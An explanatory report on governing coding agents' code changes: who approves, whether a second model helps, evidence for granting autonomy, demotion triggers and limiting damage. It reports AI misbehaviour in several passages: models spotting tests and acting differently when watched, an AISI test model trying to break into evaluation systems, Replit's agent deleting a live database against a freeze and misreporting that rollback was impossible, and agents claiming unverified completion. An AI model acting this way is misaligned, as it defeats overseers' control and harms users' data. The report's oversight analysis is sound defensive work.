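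Coding agents make it harder to say who the author is. Suppose the shop's engineer asks an agent to correct the receipts, the agent opens the change under its own account, and the engineer approves it. GitHub's records show two accounts, but only one person was involved. The engineer may well catch the agent's mistakes, but if the request itself was wrong, for instance because the engineer forgot the business customers with a head office abroad, they will probably approve the wrong code too. An intruder using the engineer's account could also request a harmful change and then approve it.

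A company can close this gap by counting the person who instructed the agent as an author. Low-risk changes may need no one else's approval. For stricter tiers, at least one approver should have had no part in the request, and Claude Approvals can require approval from a person who isn't an author. According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

An agent that writes code also shouldn't have access to an account that can approve that code. Anthropic applies this rule to PR Steward, the part of Claude Ship that repairs failing tests and resolves conflicts. It designed PR Steward not to approve or merge anything.

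### Does a different model catch what the first one missed?

Separate accounts don't help much if the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes. If each misses 40% of faults, and the reviewer misses 80% of the faults the writer missed, together they miss 32%, twice the 16% they would miss if their mistakes were unrelated.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If there were three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a similar finding about tests,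 that errors in model-written checks cluster while human errors are more widely spread.

paddo objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's flow is Claude, and looked for evidence in five weeks of personal logs. In 51 cases a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. Among the bugs was a refund that the system counted twice. About a quarter of all the other models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them.

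Paddo acknowledges that these numbers are rough. A single change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The numbers also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found new bugs too. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, pairs of reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their combined findings. Part of the benefit that paddo attributes to using a different model may therefore come from reviewing again.

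A different model can also make things worse if it is allowed to rewrite the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) paired Claude Opus 4.7 with Codex running GPT-5.5 on programming problems. Each reviewer could repair a faulty draft or break a working one:

| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
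| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude was the stronger writer in this test, and its review improved Codex's drafts, while Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse. Codex's drafts improved nearly as much when Codex reviewed them itself. Both models are now out of date, and an approver that can only block a change can't make it worse. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a second model helps just because it comes from another lab.

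Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes one way to use two models without this danger. Assembled, which makes customer-support software, has Codex and Claude Code review each change independently, in separate sandboxes. It had first tried automatically approving changes that affected only tests, which it considered the safest experiment. Meta's ban on runbooks with "test" in their names is more cautious. A faulty test can't directly harm a customer, which supports Assembled's choice, but a weakened test can let faults through in every later change. Meta's approach seems wiser where machine approvers rely on the tests.

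### When every part passes and nobody checks the whole

Adding reviewers can also fail because each one checks part of the work and nobody takes responsibility for the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs in teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

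In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1.

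Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The remedy that worked most consistently was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

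Transcripts suggest that the gap between single agents and teams arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they had noticed it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender, where the gaps were also smaller. The experiments used only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals, so the results don't predict how often ordinary software teams will have this problem.

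Approving changes one at a time can miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined. At the shop, one agent might store time zones as city names while another writes receipt code that expects a number of hours. Each change could look correct on its own, but the receipts would still be wrong. A person or agent with the authority to fix either change has to test the finished feature.

Human reviewers can leave such gaps too. In an account of Anthropic's process published by O'Reilly, the human reviewer of most changes skims for obvious problems and poor design, and assumes that the code works. This divides the work efficiently as long as the machine review is sound, but the human reviewer adds little protection against what the machine misses. The Claude Code team's rule for people is "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever merges a change responsible for what it does afterwards.

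### How often people review agents' changes on GitHub

Outside companies with formal schemes, many agent-written changes already merge without a human reviewer. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agent activity on public GitHub, examined 268 changes merged from 16 July to 14 August 2026 in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A human reviewer took part in 45.5% of them.

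For 7 May to 5 June, Amplifying had reported a figure of 55.7% of 230 changes. At this sample size, each percentage could be off by about six points either way, so a ten-point fall is probably more than chance if the samples were random. It may not mean that developers became less careful, because the mix of agents also changed. ZCode, whose changes had a human reviewer 13.3% of the time, appears only in the later list. Among agents in both lists, the rate fell for Cursor, Devin and Codex but rose for Claude Code (33.3% to 44.4%) and slightly for GitHub Copilot (78.3% to 79.5%). Some of these rates may be based on a few dozen changes or fewer.

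A recorded review doesn't show that anybody read the code closely, and a developer working alone may have read every line before opening the change without leaving a trace on GitHub. Still, the figures suggest that in public projects, merges without a recorded second reader are now about as common as merges with one. Few of these projects are likely to have eligibility rules or risk scores like Meta's to decide which changes can go without a second reader.

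### Approving the release

The merge decision matters more the sooner code reaches customers. At Intercom, merged code is running in production 12 minutes later on average, so whoever approves the merge has in practice approved the release. The company argues that frequent small releases are safer because faults are easier to find and undo. This argument is good for faults that someone notices quickly but weaker for faults that stay hidden.

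The Claude Code team leaves more time between the merge and the release. It tries a new feature internally, then releases it to users who have chosen to receive the latest version, and finally to those on the stable version. The feature's author and the engineer on duty watch for problems. A team that releases in these stages can check the code less thoroughly at the merge, provided that someone is watching and the early users use the new code.

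An edit that turns on a feature flag should go into the same tier as the code it activates. New payment code that is switched off behind a flag can't harm anyone, so a risk classifier might reasonably treat its merge as routine. Turning it on may take a one-word edit to a settings file, which could look routine as well. An agent could then put new payment code in front of customers through two changes that were each rated low-risk.

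For low-risk work, a company can widen a release automatically while error counts stay normal. A wrong date on a receipt produces no error, so when a change could affect customers without raising error counts, a person should look at real output before the next group gets it. The shop could give the new receipts to its own staff for a week and check a few purchases made close to midnight. For the backfill, it could fill in time zones for 1,000 customers and have someone compare a sample with their addresses before approving the other 399,000.

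## Judging the evidence for more autonomy

Once a company has decided who approves each kind of change, it will want to promote an agent for the kinds of task it does well, which means moving those tasks to a tier with less human approval. Published rules differ widely in how much evidence they require for promotion.

### Four published rules

Kang's framework for banks lets a type of task move to a lighter tier of oversight after at least 20 clean deployments in a row. Monitoring must have found no anomalies, people must have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance department must agree. If the 5% limit covers the same stretch of work, a task with 20 deployments can have one rejected change (1 in 21 is 4.8%) but not two.

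Meta's RADAR system, which merges low-risk changes automatically, accepts a runbook only if, over the last 60 days, it has had no production incidents, a low revert rate, a low rate of human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. Adams and colleagues don't publish the last three thresholds. RADAR will block a runbook with a history of reverts even if it makes the same edits as one that qualifies.

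Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose gates based on proof. They treat an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim, which needs an independent check after the last edit, such as a test or a trial run of the program. Their levels apply separately to each class of task, and the upper three work roughly like this:

- At L2, an agent can edit code and hand it back without approval for each step. It must have proof for every claim of completion or flag the claim as unverified.
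- At L3, it can run other agents that build on each other's work. It must have proof for at least 95% of its claims on a set of reference tasks, and the company must be able to trace every file that passes between agents.
- At L4, it can merge and deploy within a policy. Each piece of work needs a signed record of its origin and a test against a known right answer.

Ordinary work falls far short of what these gates require. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 sessions by one developer and found proof for only 42% of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code. An estimated 23% of code-editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit. One developer's sessions can't establish a general rate, and the developer may have tested some work by hand, which their prototype couldn't detect. But the prototype detects only that a check ran, so it counts a failed test as proof.

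The fourth rule comes from *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), where it applies to assistants that learn one professional's way of working. It could apply equally well to coding agents.

| | Kang | Meta's runbooks | Soei | Digital Apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much evidence? | 20 clean deployments in a row | 60 days and a minimum number of merged changes | A scorecard for each class of task | Batches of N outputs |
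| Which faults does the rule tolerate? | No anomalies; under 5% of changes rejected | No incidents; low revert and rejection rates | At L3, up to 5% of claims without proof | Corrections up to a set rate |
| Who agrees? | Compliance staff | Meta vets each runbook when it joins RADAR | No separate sign-off once the agent meets the gate | A named human decision each time |

### The Digital Apprentice formula

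An agent in this scheme starts by observing. It can then write drafts that a person reviews in full (L0), propose outputs that a person approves (L1), and finally act alone under monitoring (L2). The step from observing to L0 needs only a person's authorisation. Every later step must satisfy this formula:

Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The agent moves from level i to level i+1 if, and only if (⇔), everything on the right is true. The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The conditions refer to windows, which are batches of N consecutive outputs for one skill. Wₜ is the current window, and Wₜ₋ₖ is the window k places earlier. Weber and Taneja use k = 3. For each output x, c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct it and 0 otherwise. The correction rate of a window is then

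ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x)

where |W| is the number of outputs in the window and Σ adds up c(x) for all of them. The remaining symbols are:

- C1 is net improvement, ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ). The correction rate must be lower than it was k windows ago.
- C2 is a low remaining rate, ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, where τ_corr is a limit that the company chooses.
- SCORER is true if the company has a validated automatic scorer. Q1 then has to hold as well: (1/|W|) Σ 1[Q(x) ≥ τ] ≥ p. Here Q(x) is the score of output x, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. At least a share p of the outputs must reach the acceptable score.
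- H_auth is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and 0 otherwise.

C1 blocks the best agents because it requires the correction rate to fall from one window to the next. With windows of 50 outputs and a limit of 4%, an agent whose correction rate goes from 10% to 8%, 6% and then 4% passes both conditions. An agent that has never needed a correction stays at 0%, which cannot fall any further, so it fails C1 however long it continues.

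Changing "<" to "≤" would let the perfect agent pass, but not one whose correction rate rose from 0% to 2% because of a single correction. C1 is also weak evidence of improvement. If people corrected a constant 2% of an agent's outputs on average, the agent would still pass C1 by luck about a third of the time in windows of 50, and it would get another chance with each new window. A better rule would drop C1 and require C2 to hold for several windows in a row. Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the scoring of outputs but not the promotion rule, so it provides no evidence of how the formula works in practice.

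### What a clean record proves

If each change has the same chance f of failing, and failures are independent, the chance that n changes in a row all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 successful changes in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and one that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance.

A clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate f that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For 20 changes, the cutoff is f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%. Kang's 20 deployments are therefore compatible with an agent that fails on about one change in seven.

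| Clean changes in a row | Highest compatible failure rate (95% confidence) | Time needed at five changes per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4 days |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4 weeks |
| 299 | 1.0% | 12 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Over 2 years |

For records of more than about 50 changes with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of changes gives nearly the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A single failure makes the required record much longer, and it then takes 473 changes to bring that bound below 1%.

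Kang's rule is even weaker if the count restarts after a failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time would then reach 20 clean changes in a row after about 72 changes on average, and any agent that sometimes succeeds would eventually reach 20. A company should fix the number of changes in advance and count every failure among them.

Meta's 60-day period provides stronger evidence for runbooks that merge more changes. Daily caps for runbooks range from 10 to 2,000 changes. A runbook that merged 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident would have 600 clean changes, enough to put its incident rate below 0.5%. At 100 changes a day, the limit would be 0.05%. The minimum number of changes, which Meta has not published, therefore matters more than the length of the period.

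These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a runbook. Six thousand deletions of dead code from similar files may test only a few situations. If the agent then reaches code written in another style, it may get every file there wrong. A company should look at how varied the changes were as well as how many there were.

A clean record also depends on the people who checked the work. In Kang's tier 2, a person approves each release, so 20 clean deployments show that the agent and the reviewer did well together. If the agent gets 10% of changes wrong and the reviewer catches 95% of those, about one deployment in 180 is faulty, and 20 clean ones are likely. After a promotion to tier 3, which has no reviewer, one in ten would be faulty. Kang's limit on rejections protects against this only if the reviewer is paying attention, in which case they would have rejected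 9.5% of the changes.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single edit. If a developer reads the edit before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same edit unread, the company also needs to know how serious a failure would be and whether the agent behaves consistently. A subtle mistake may then go unnoticed until it causes trouble in production.

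### Rare and severe failures

When failures are rare, it takes a long record to judge an agent. About 0.17% of changes caused incidents in the data that Abreu and colleagues used to test Meta's risk models, so an agent would need nearly 1,800 changes without an incident to show that it does no worse. A team that runs eight backfills a year would need two and a half years to reach Kang's 20 and 37 years to reach 299.

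The acceptable failure rate also depends on what a failure costs. If the online shop can tolerate an average loss of $1 per change, it can accept a 1% failure rate when each failure costs $100 to fix. If a failure destroys a database and costs $1 million, the rate has to be below one in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million changes without such a failure, so in practice no agent's record will be long enough to justify the promotion.

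A simple correction rate doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. In Weber and Taneja's formula, c(x) is 1 whether the agent misspells a comment or deletes a table. Meta's rule is better in this respect because it has separate requirements for incidents, reverts and rejections.

To guard against severe failures, a company should rely on limits that apply regardless of the agent's record, such as withholding the live database's password or making deletions reversible. It can also count warning signs, which are more common than disasters. If a sandbox blocked three attempts to reach the live database during 300 changes, the company has a good reason to refuse the agent more autonomy, even though nothing went wrong.

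### When the reviewer stops noticing

A low correction rate may mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewer notices few of them. The correction rate is the agent's fault rate multiplied by the share of faults the reviewer notices. An agent with a 10% fault rate whose reviewer notices half the faults therefore has a correction rate of 5%, the same as an agent with a 5% fault rate whose reviewer notices every fault.

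If the reviewer then tires and notices only one fault in five, the correction rate falls to 2%. The agent is no better, but its record now satisfies both C1 and C2 under a 4% limit. The formula could therefore promote an agent because its reviewer is missing more faults. If one reviewer's attention dropped as steeply as the blocking rate did over long sessions in Anthropic's test with planted commands, the correction rate would fall by about 70%.

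Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and say a company should monitor its reviewers' engagement. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something. Both measures are easy to collect, but a reviewer can leave a page open for ten minutes without reading it, and reviewers also make changes less often when the agent improves.

Planting faults is a more direct test, and Weber and Taneja recommend doing it periodically. Someone takes sound changes, adds a known fault to each and mixes them into the reviewer's normal queue. The share the reviewer catches is an estimate of d, and dividing the correction rate by d estimates the true fault rate. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted faults, d is about 50%, and a 5% correction rate implies a 10% fault rate. With only 40 planted faults, d could plausibly be from 35% to 65%, so the fault rate could be from about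 8% to 14%.

A clean record also needs to be longer if reviewers miss faults. When they notice every fault, 299 changes without a correction are enough evidence that the fault rate is below 1%, but when they notice only half, it takes about 600.

The planted faults need to resemble the agent's real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. A misspelt variable name is easier to spot than a time zone that the agent guessed from a head office's address. Faults that got past earlier reviews are good ones to plant. The company also has to block the changes that contain planted faults from merging, so that a fault the reviewer misses can't reach customers. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not which changes contain them.

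Reviewers can also reject sound work, and giving them changes already known to be sound measures how often they do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects) 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Without knowing where the changes came from, the maintainers accepted only 68%. They lacked their usual automated tests, and project standards can change over the years, which may explain some of the rejections. Still, an author whose code was good enough to merge could fail Kang's 5% limit by a wide margin.

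Automated checks can be tested the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests. AISI estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### Which evidence counts for most

Companies can draw on at least five kinds of evidence, which run here from weakest to strongest as support for a promotion.

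| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Success on a standard set of problems | The problems aren't the company's own, and the model may have seen them in training |
| Passing tests | Whether the code does what the tests check | Tests miss some faults and most poor design |
| Human edits | What reviewers corrected in real work | Depends on the reviewers' attention and taste |
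| Shadow running | What the lighter tier would have let through | People still have to review everything, and can miss faults |
| Reverts and incidents | Trouble in live use | Rare, late and incomplete |

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and uses tests to check whether they solved them. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Newer benchmarks come closer to measuring what a company needs to know. FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June, measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code, and more than 20 maintainers built its tasks and wrote the marking criteria (AI Beat, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that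 capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A benchmark can help a company choose which model to try, but it can't show how the model will handle the company's own code.

METR's study gives the best evidence on whether code that passes tests is good enough to accept. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that agents wrote to solve SWE-bench Verified problems. Even after METR adjusted for the 68% acceptance rate of human code, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

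METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on agents. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Current models may do considerably better. A failed test was much more informative than a passed one. METR had maintainers review some of the changes that failed, and they found a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems covered. A company can safely let a failed test block a merge, but a pass isn't a good enough reason to skip review.

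Human edits to an agent's changes give a company evidence from its own work, and they accumulate quickly. Adams and colleagues report that 59% of the changes from Meta's runbook agent merged without human revisions, so people revised about 41%. At that rate, 300 changes would include about 120 with revisions and quite possibly no incidents. A company can use edits to compare runbooks or spot a trend, provided it also measures its reviewers.

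Kang recommends shadow running for testing the classifier that assigns tiers. It also suits deciding whether to promote an agent to a tier with more autonomy. The agent works as before, and software records which changes would have merged without human review under the proposed tier. People review every change without seeing those records.

Imagine a team that tries this with an agent that updates software components. Over two months, reviewers check 480 updates that would otherwise have merged unread and find serious faults in two. They also catch 30 of 40 planted faults, so they notice about 75%. The best estimate of the fault rate is 0.56% (2 ÷ 480 ÷ 0.75), but because the reviewers found so few faults, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. If the team had decided beforehand to accept no more than 1%, it should continue the trial. It would need about 840 updates in total, with no more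 faults found, to be confident of meeting its limit.

Reverts and incidents are the strongest evidence because they reflect what happened in use and depend less on a reviewer's taste. But they become informative only after thousands of changes, and they leave out faults that nobody has noticed. A change that merged yesterday has had little time to fail, so the count should include only changes that have been live for perhaps a month. For an agent's first promotion, shadow running with planted faults is usually the best evidence a company can get without exposing customers to changes that nobody has read.

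### One kind of task and one model

How well an agent does one kind of task is weak evidence of how well it will do another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For August to mid-October 2026, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% for writing code for running models and serving them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

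A combined record would hide the difference. An agent that did 90 monitoring tasks for every 10 serving tasks would succeed about 74% of the time overall. If a company gave the agent more autonomy based on that figure, it would have more freedom to write serving code, where it fails three times in four. If the tasks were split evenly, the overall rate would fall to 52% even though the agent was no worse at either task.

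Success rates also vary with task length. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rates in March were 23% and 13%, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Similarly, after an agent is promoted to more autonomy, people who trust it may start giving it harder work under the same task name, and its old record then no longer applies.

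Narrow task types make an agent's track record more relevant but slower to build. Meta's runbooks are a good compromise because each covers a single job, often repeated at high volume. A small company may have to use broader task types or keep a person in the process.

An agent's record also becomes weaker evidence when its model changes. When METR compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model passed the tests far more often, but maintainers found more cases in which its code passed without properly fixing the problem. An upgrade can therefore improve an agent overall while increasing the kind of fault that automated checks miss. Meta's published criteria attach a record to a runbook and don't mention the model behind it.

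If a company reset an agent's record with each new model, changed models every two months and required 299 clean changes, the agent would have to produce about seven a day to qualify before the next model arrived. Khan and Kumar K S suggest replaying the same tasks with the old and new versions and comparing the results, which could also give grounds for demotion. Good replay results justify shortening the new version's shadow run, but not skipping it. The same applies to large changes in an agent's instructions, tools or permissions, since any of these can alter its behaviour as much as a new model can.

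### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognise that a replay is a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect and behave differently in daily use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such behaviour becomes harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are probably better at hiding it.

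AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

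Models may also cheat to pass. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert.

Trials give more reliable evidence about an agent's ordinary bugs than about its conduct. A model that misreads a date format will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, so evidence about such bugs should carry over fairly well to production. But an agent may respect every limit in a trial and then overstep one when nobody seems to be watching.

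Test environments should use realistic data and tool responses, because an agent can recognize a test from inconsistencies. Shadow running has an advantage because the tasks are real. But an agent could still learn from its instructions that a person will read everything it writes, so the instructions should be the same in both tiers. After the promotion, the company can have people review a random sample of the agent's finished changes. If the fault rate is clearly higher than in the shadow run, the earlier record was a poor guide to how the agent works unsupervised.

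## Withdrawing autonomy and undoing mistakes

An agent can pass a long trial and still get worse later. Published schemes mostly withdraw autonomy automatically when results decline but require a person to approve any increase.

Wrongly promoting an agent is worse than wrongly demoting it, because faults in code nobody has reviewed reach customers, while a wrong demotion takes up some of reviewers' time and the company can reverse it. Delay also does more harm when the decision is a demotion. If the person who must approve the change is on holiday, an agent awaiting promotion stays under review, but one awaiting demotion keeps merging code without review. People may also hesitate to demote an agent because the team depends on its output and they will have to review its changes themselves.

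If a runbook that merges 1,000 changes a day loses its autonomy tier, reviewers face 1,000 more changes a day and may start approving them unread. It is better to let most of them wait, since dead code can stay where it is for a week.

### What triggers a demotion

| Scheme | What triggers a demotion | How autonomy returns |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | Correction rate above a limit, or work too unlike what the agent has handled before | The agent passes the promotion rule again, with a new human authorisation |
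| Kang | An anomaly, a security incident, wider scope, a regulatory change or a new link to a strategic function | 20 clean deployments, few rejections and approval from compliance staff |
| Soei | A measure passes its limit in replayed tasks or in production | The agent meets the evidence gate again |
| Meta's runbooks | An incident, or too many reverts or human rejections, in the last 60 days | The record clears with time, unless the runbook is on the denylist |

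The Digital Apprentice trigger counts human corrections, but at the top tier people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate will probably fall after a promotion whether or not the work is good. The trigger can work only if someone keeps reviewing a sample of the agent's work. Weber and Taneja also don't give a number for the correction rate above which an agent is demoted. It should be higher than the rate allowed for promotion, or an agent near the limit will keep moving between tiers.

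Three of Kang's five triggers are unrelated to the agent's performance. If a regulator adds a function to its list, or a routine script starts feeding data to credit approval, the agent's earlier record no longer applies to the work. A single anomaly is also enough to trigger stricter oversight, which is strict if the monitoring is unreliable. If the monitoring raised a false anomaly on 2% of deployments, a task would need about 25 deployments to get 20 clean ones in a row, and would then stay in its lighter tier for about 50 before the next false anomaly. It would spend a third of its deployments under stricter oversight even though nothing was wrong.

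Soei's replays could catch a worse model before it touches production. Khan and Kumar K S give the example of an agent that loses its autonomy level because a model upgrade makes it hand back more work without checking it. They haven't built the part that would enforce the demotion.

Of the four sets of rules, only Meta's are known to run at scale. Adams and colleagues describe a permanent denylist for runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas, and controls for pausing automation after a safety incident. They don't explain which incidents lead to a permanent ban and which only count against a runbook for 60 days. They acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, that some reverts are precautionary, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident. A trigger based on counts of incidents and reverts will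 therefore sometimes miss a bad runbook or demote a good one.

A company also has to decide how much autonomy to withdraw. Demoting a single runbook is enough if the problem is a bad prompt in that runbook, but if the underlying model has got worse, every task that uses it is suspect. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent from changes in what people want and in how the company scores the work. If corrections rise because a team has adopted a new style, the agent needs new instructions more than a lower tier.

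### Setting the trigger

Suppose people normally correct 1% of an agent's changes, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 5%. It reviews the changes in windows of 100 and demotes the agent if a window has four or more corrections. If each change is independent of the others, this rule will wrongly demote an agent still at 1% in about 2% of windows. It will catch a rise to 5% in about 74% of windows, but a rise to 3% in only 35%.

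At a 2% false-alarm rate, a company with 50 kinds of task would wrongly demote about one of them in each round of windows.

The table compares this rule with using smaller windows and with reviewing only a sample. It assumes that the company counts corrections at the end of each window and that the slip starts at the beginning of one.

| Corrections that trigger demotion | False alarms per window at 1% | Windows that catch a rise to 5% | Average changes before demotion at 5% | Average changes between false alarms at 1% |
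|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 1.7% | 26% | 76 | 1,190 |
| 3 in 50 | 1.4% | 46% | 109 | 3,600 |
| 4 in 100 | 1.8% | 74% | 135 | 5,400 |
| 4 in 100, with one change in ten reviewed | 1.8% | 74% | 1,350 | 54,000 |

A smaller window is less likely to catch a drop in the agent's performance, but the next window comes sooner, so on average the agent is demoted earlier. Smaller windows also cause more false alarms. Where a fault is expensive, earlier demotion is probably worth the extra false alarms.

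Sampling has a much larger effect. At 20 changes per working day, the agent is demoted after about a week on average if reviewers check every change, and after about three months if they check one in ten. By the end of those three months, the agent has merged around 67 faulty changes, and reviewers have looked at about seven of them. With sampled review, the smaller window of 20 makes more sense because it would reduce the average to about 760 changes before demotion, with a false alarm every 11,900 changes.

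These figures also assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice half, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the four-in-100 rule catches it in only 24% of windows.

Weber and Taneja suggest that monitoring can use a rolling window, which always covers the most recent changes. The company then catches a slip sooner because it doesn't wait for a batch to end. However, with more windows to check, four corrections are more likely to fall within one of them by chance, so the false-alarm rate will be higher than the table shows.

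For a severe fault, such as an attempt to delete live data, a single case should be enough.

Demoting an agent stops new unread changes but doesn't affect earlier ones. The company should hold any changes that have passed the automated checks but not yet merged, and have someone review those merged since the trouble probably began. To find them, it needs a record of which agent and model produced each change. Khan and Kumar K S argue that companies need such records before they grant autonomy, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

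### Limiting the damage in the meantime

A daily cap limits how many bad changes an agent can merge before anyone notices a fault. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, a Meta runbook capped at 10 changes a day can merge at most 30 bad changes, while one capped at 2,000 can merge up to 6,000. Meta gives the highest caps to runbooks with established safety records, so the runbooks people have least reason to watch can merge the most bad changes. A sensible cap also depends on how quickly engineers can clean up. If they can check and revert 200 changes a day, 6,000 would take them 30 days.

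Staged release limits how many customers a fault reaches. If the online shop uses new receipt code for 2% of its customers for two days, a date error affects only those customers' receipts from those two days. A feature flag limits how long the fault lasts, since an engineer can switch the code off without waiting for a revert to pass its tests and go live. Reverting also gets harder over time, because other changes start to depend on the faulty one.

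Flags and staged releases protect only against code that goes through the release process. An agent that can run commands on the live database can bypass both, so its credentials have to be limited to read-only access where it only needs to read, and to one system instead of the whole account.

The last safeguard is a tested rollback. The shop can test last night's backup by restoring it into an empty database and comparing the result with the live data. It should also keep backups somewhere the agent can't access with its credentials. According to Particle News, the command that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups stored alongside it.

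### Replit's agent and a live database

Replit lets people build and host apps by describing them. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business site SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent could change live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and real users, as Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* explains. Lemkin had asked for an approval step only in words, and nothing in the software made the agent wait for his answer. SaaStr adds that Replit had no planning-only mode, so he couldn't discuss ideas with the agent without putting the live app at risk.

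The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage for advice on whether the damage can be repaired.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Developers then had to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy. Restricting access is a stronger fix than making the agent better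 behaved, because the limit doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

### Amazon's disputed outages

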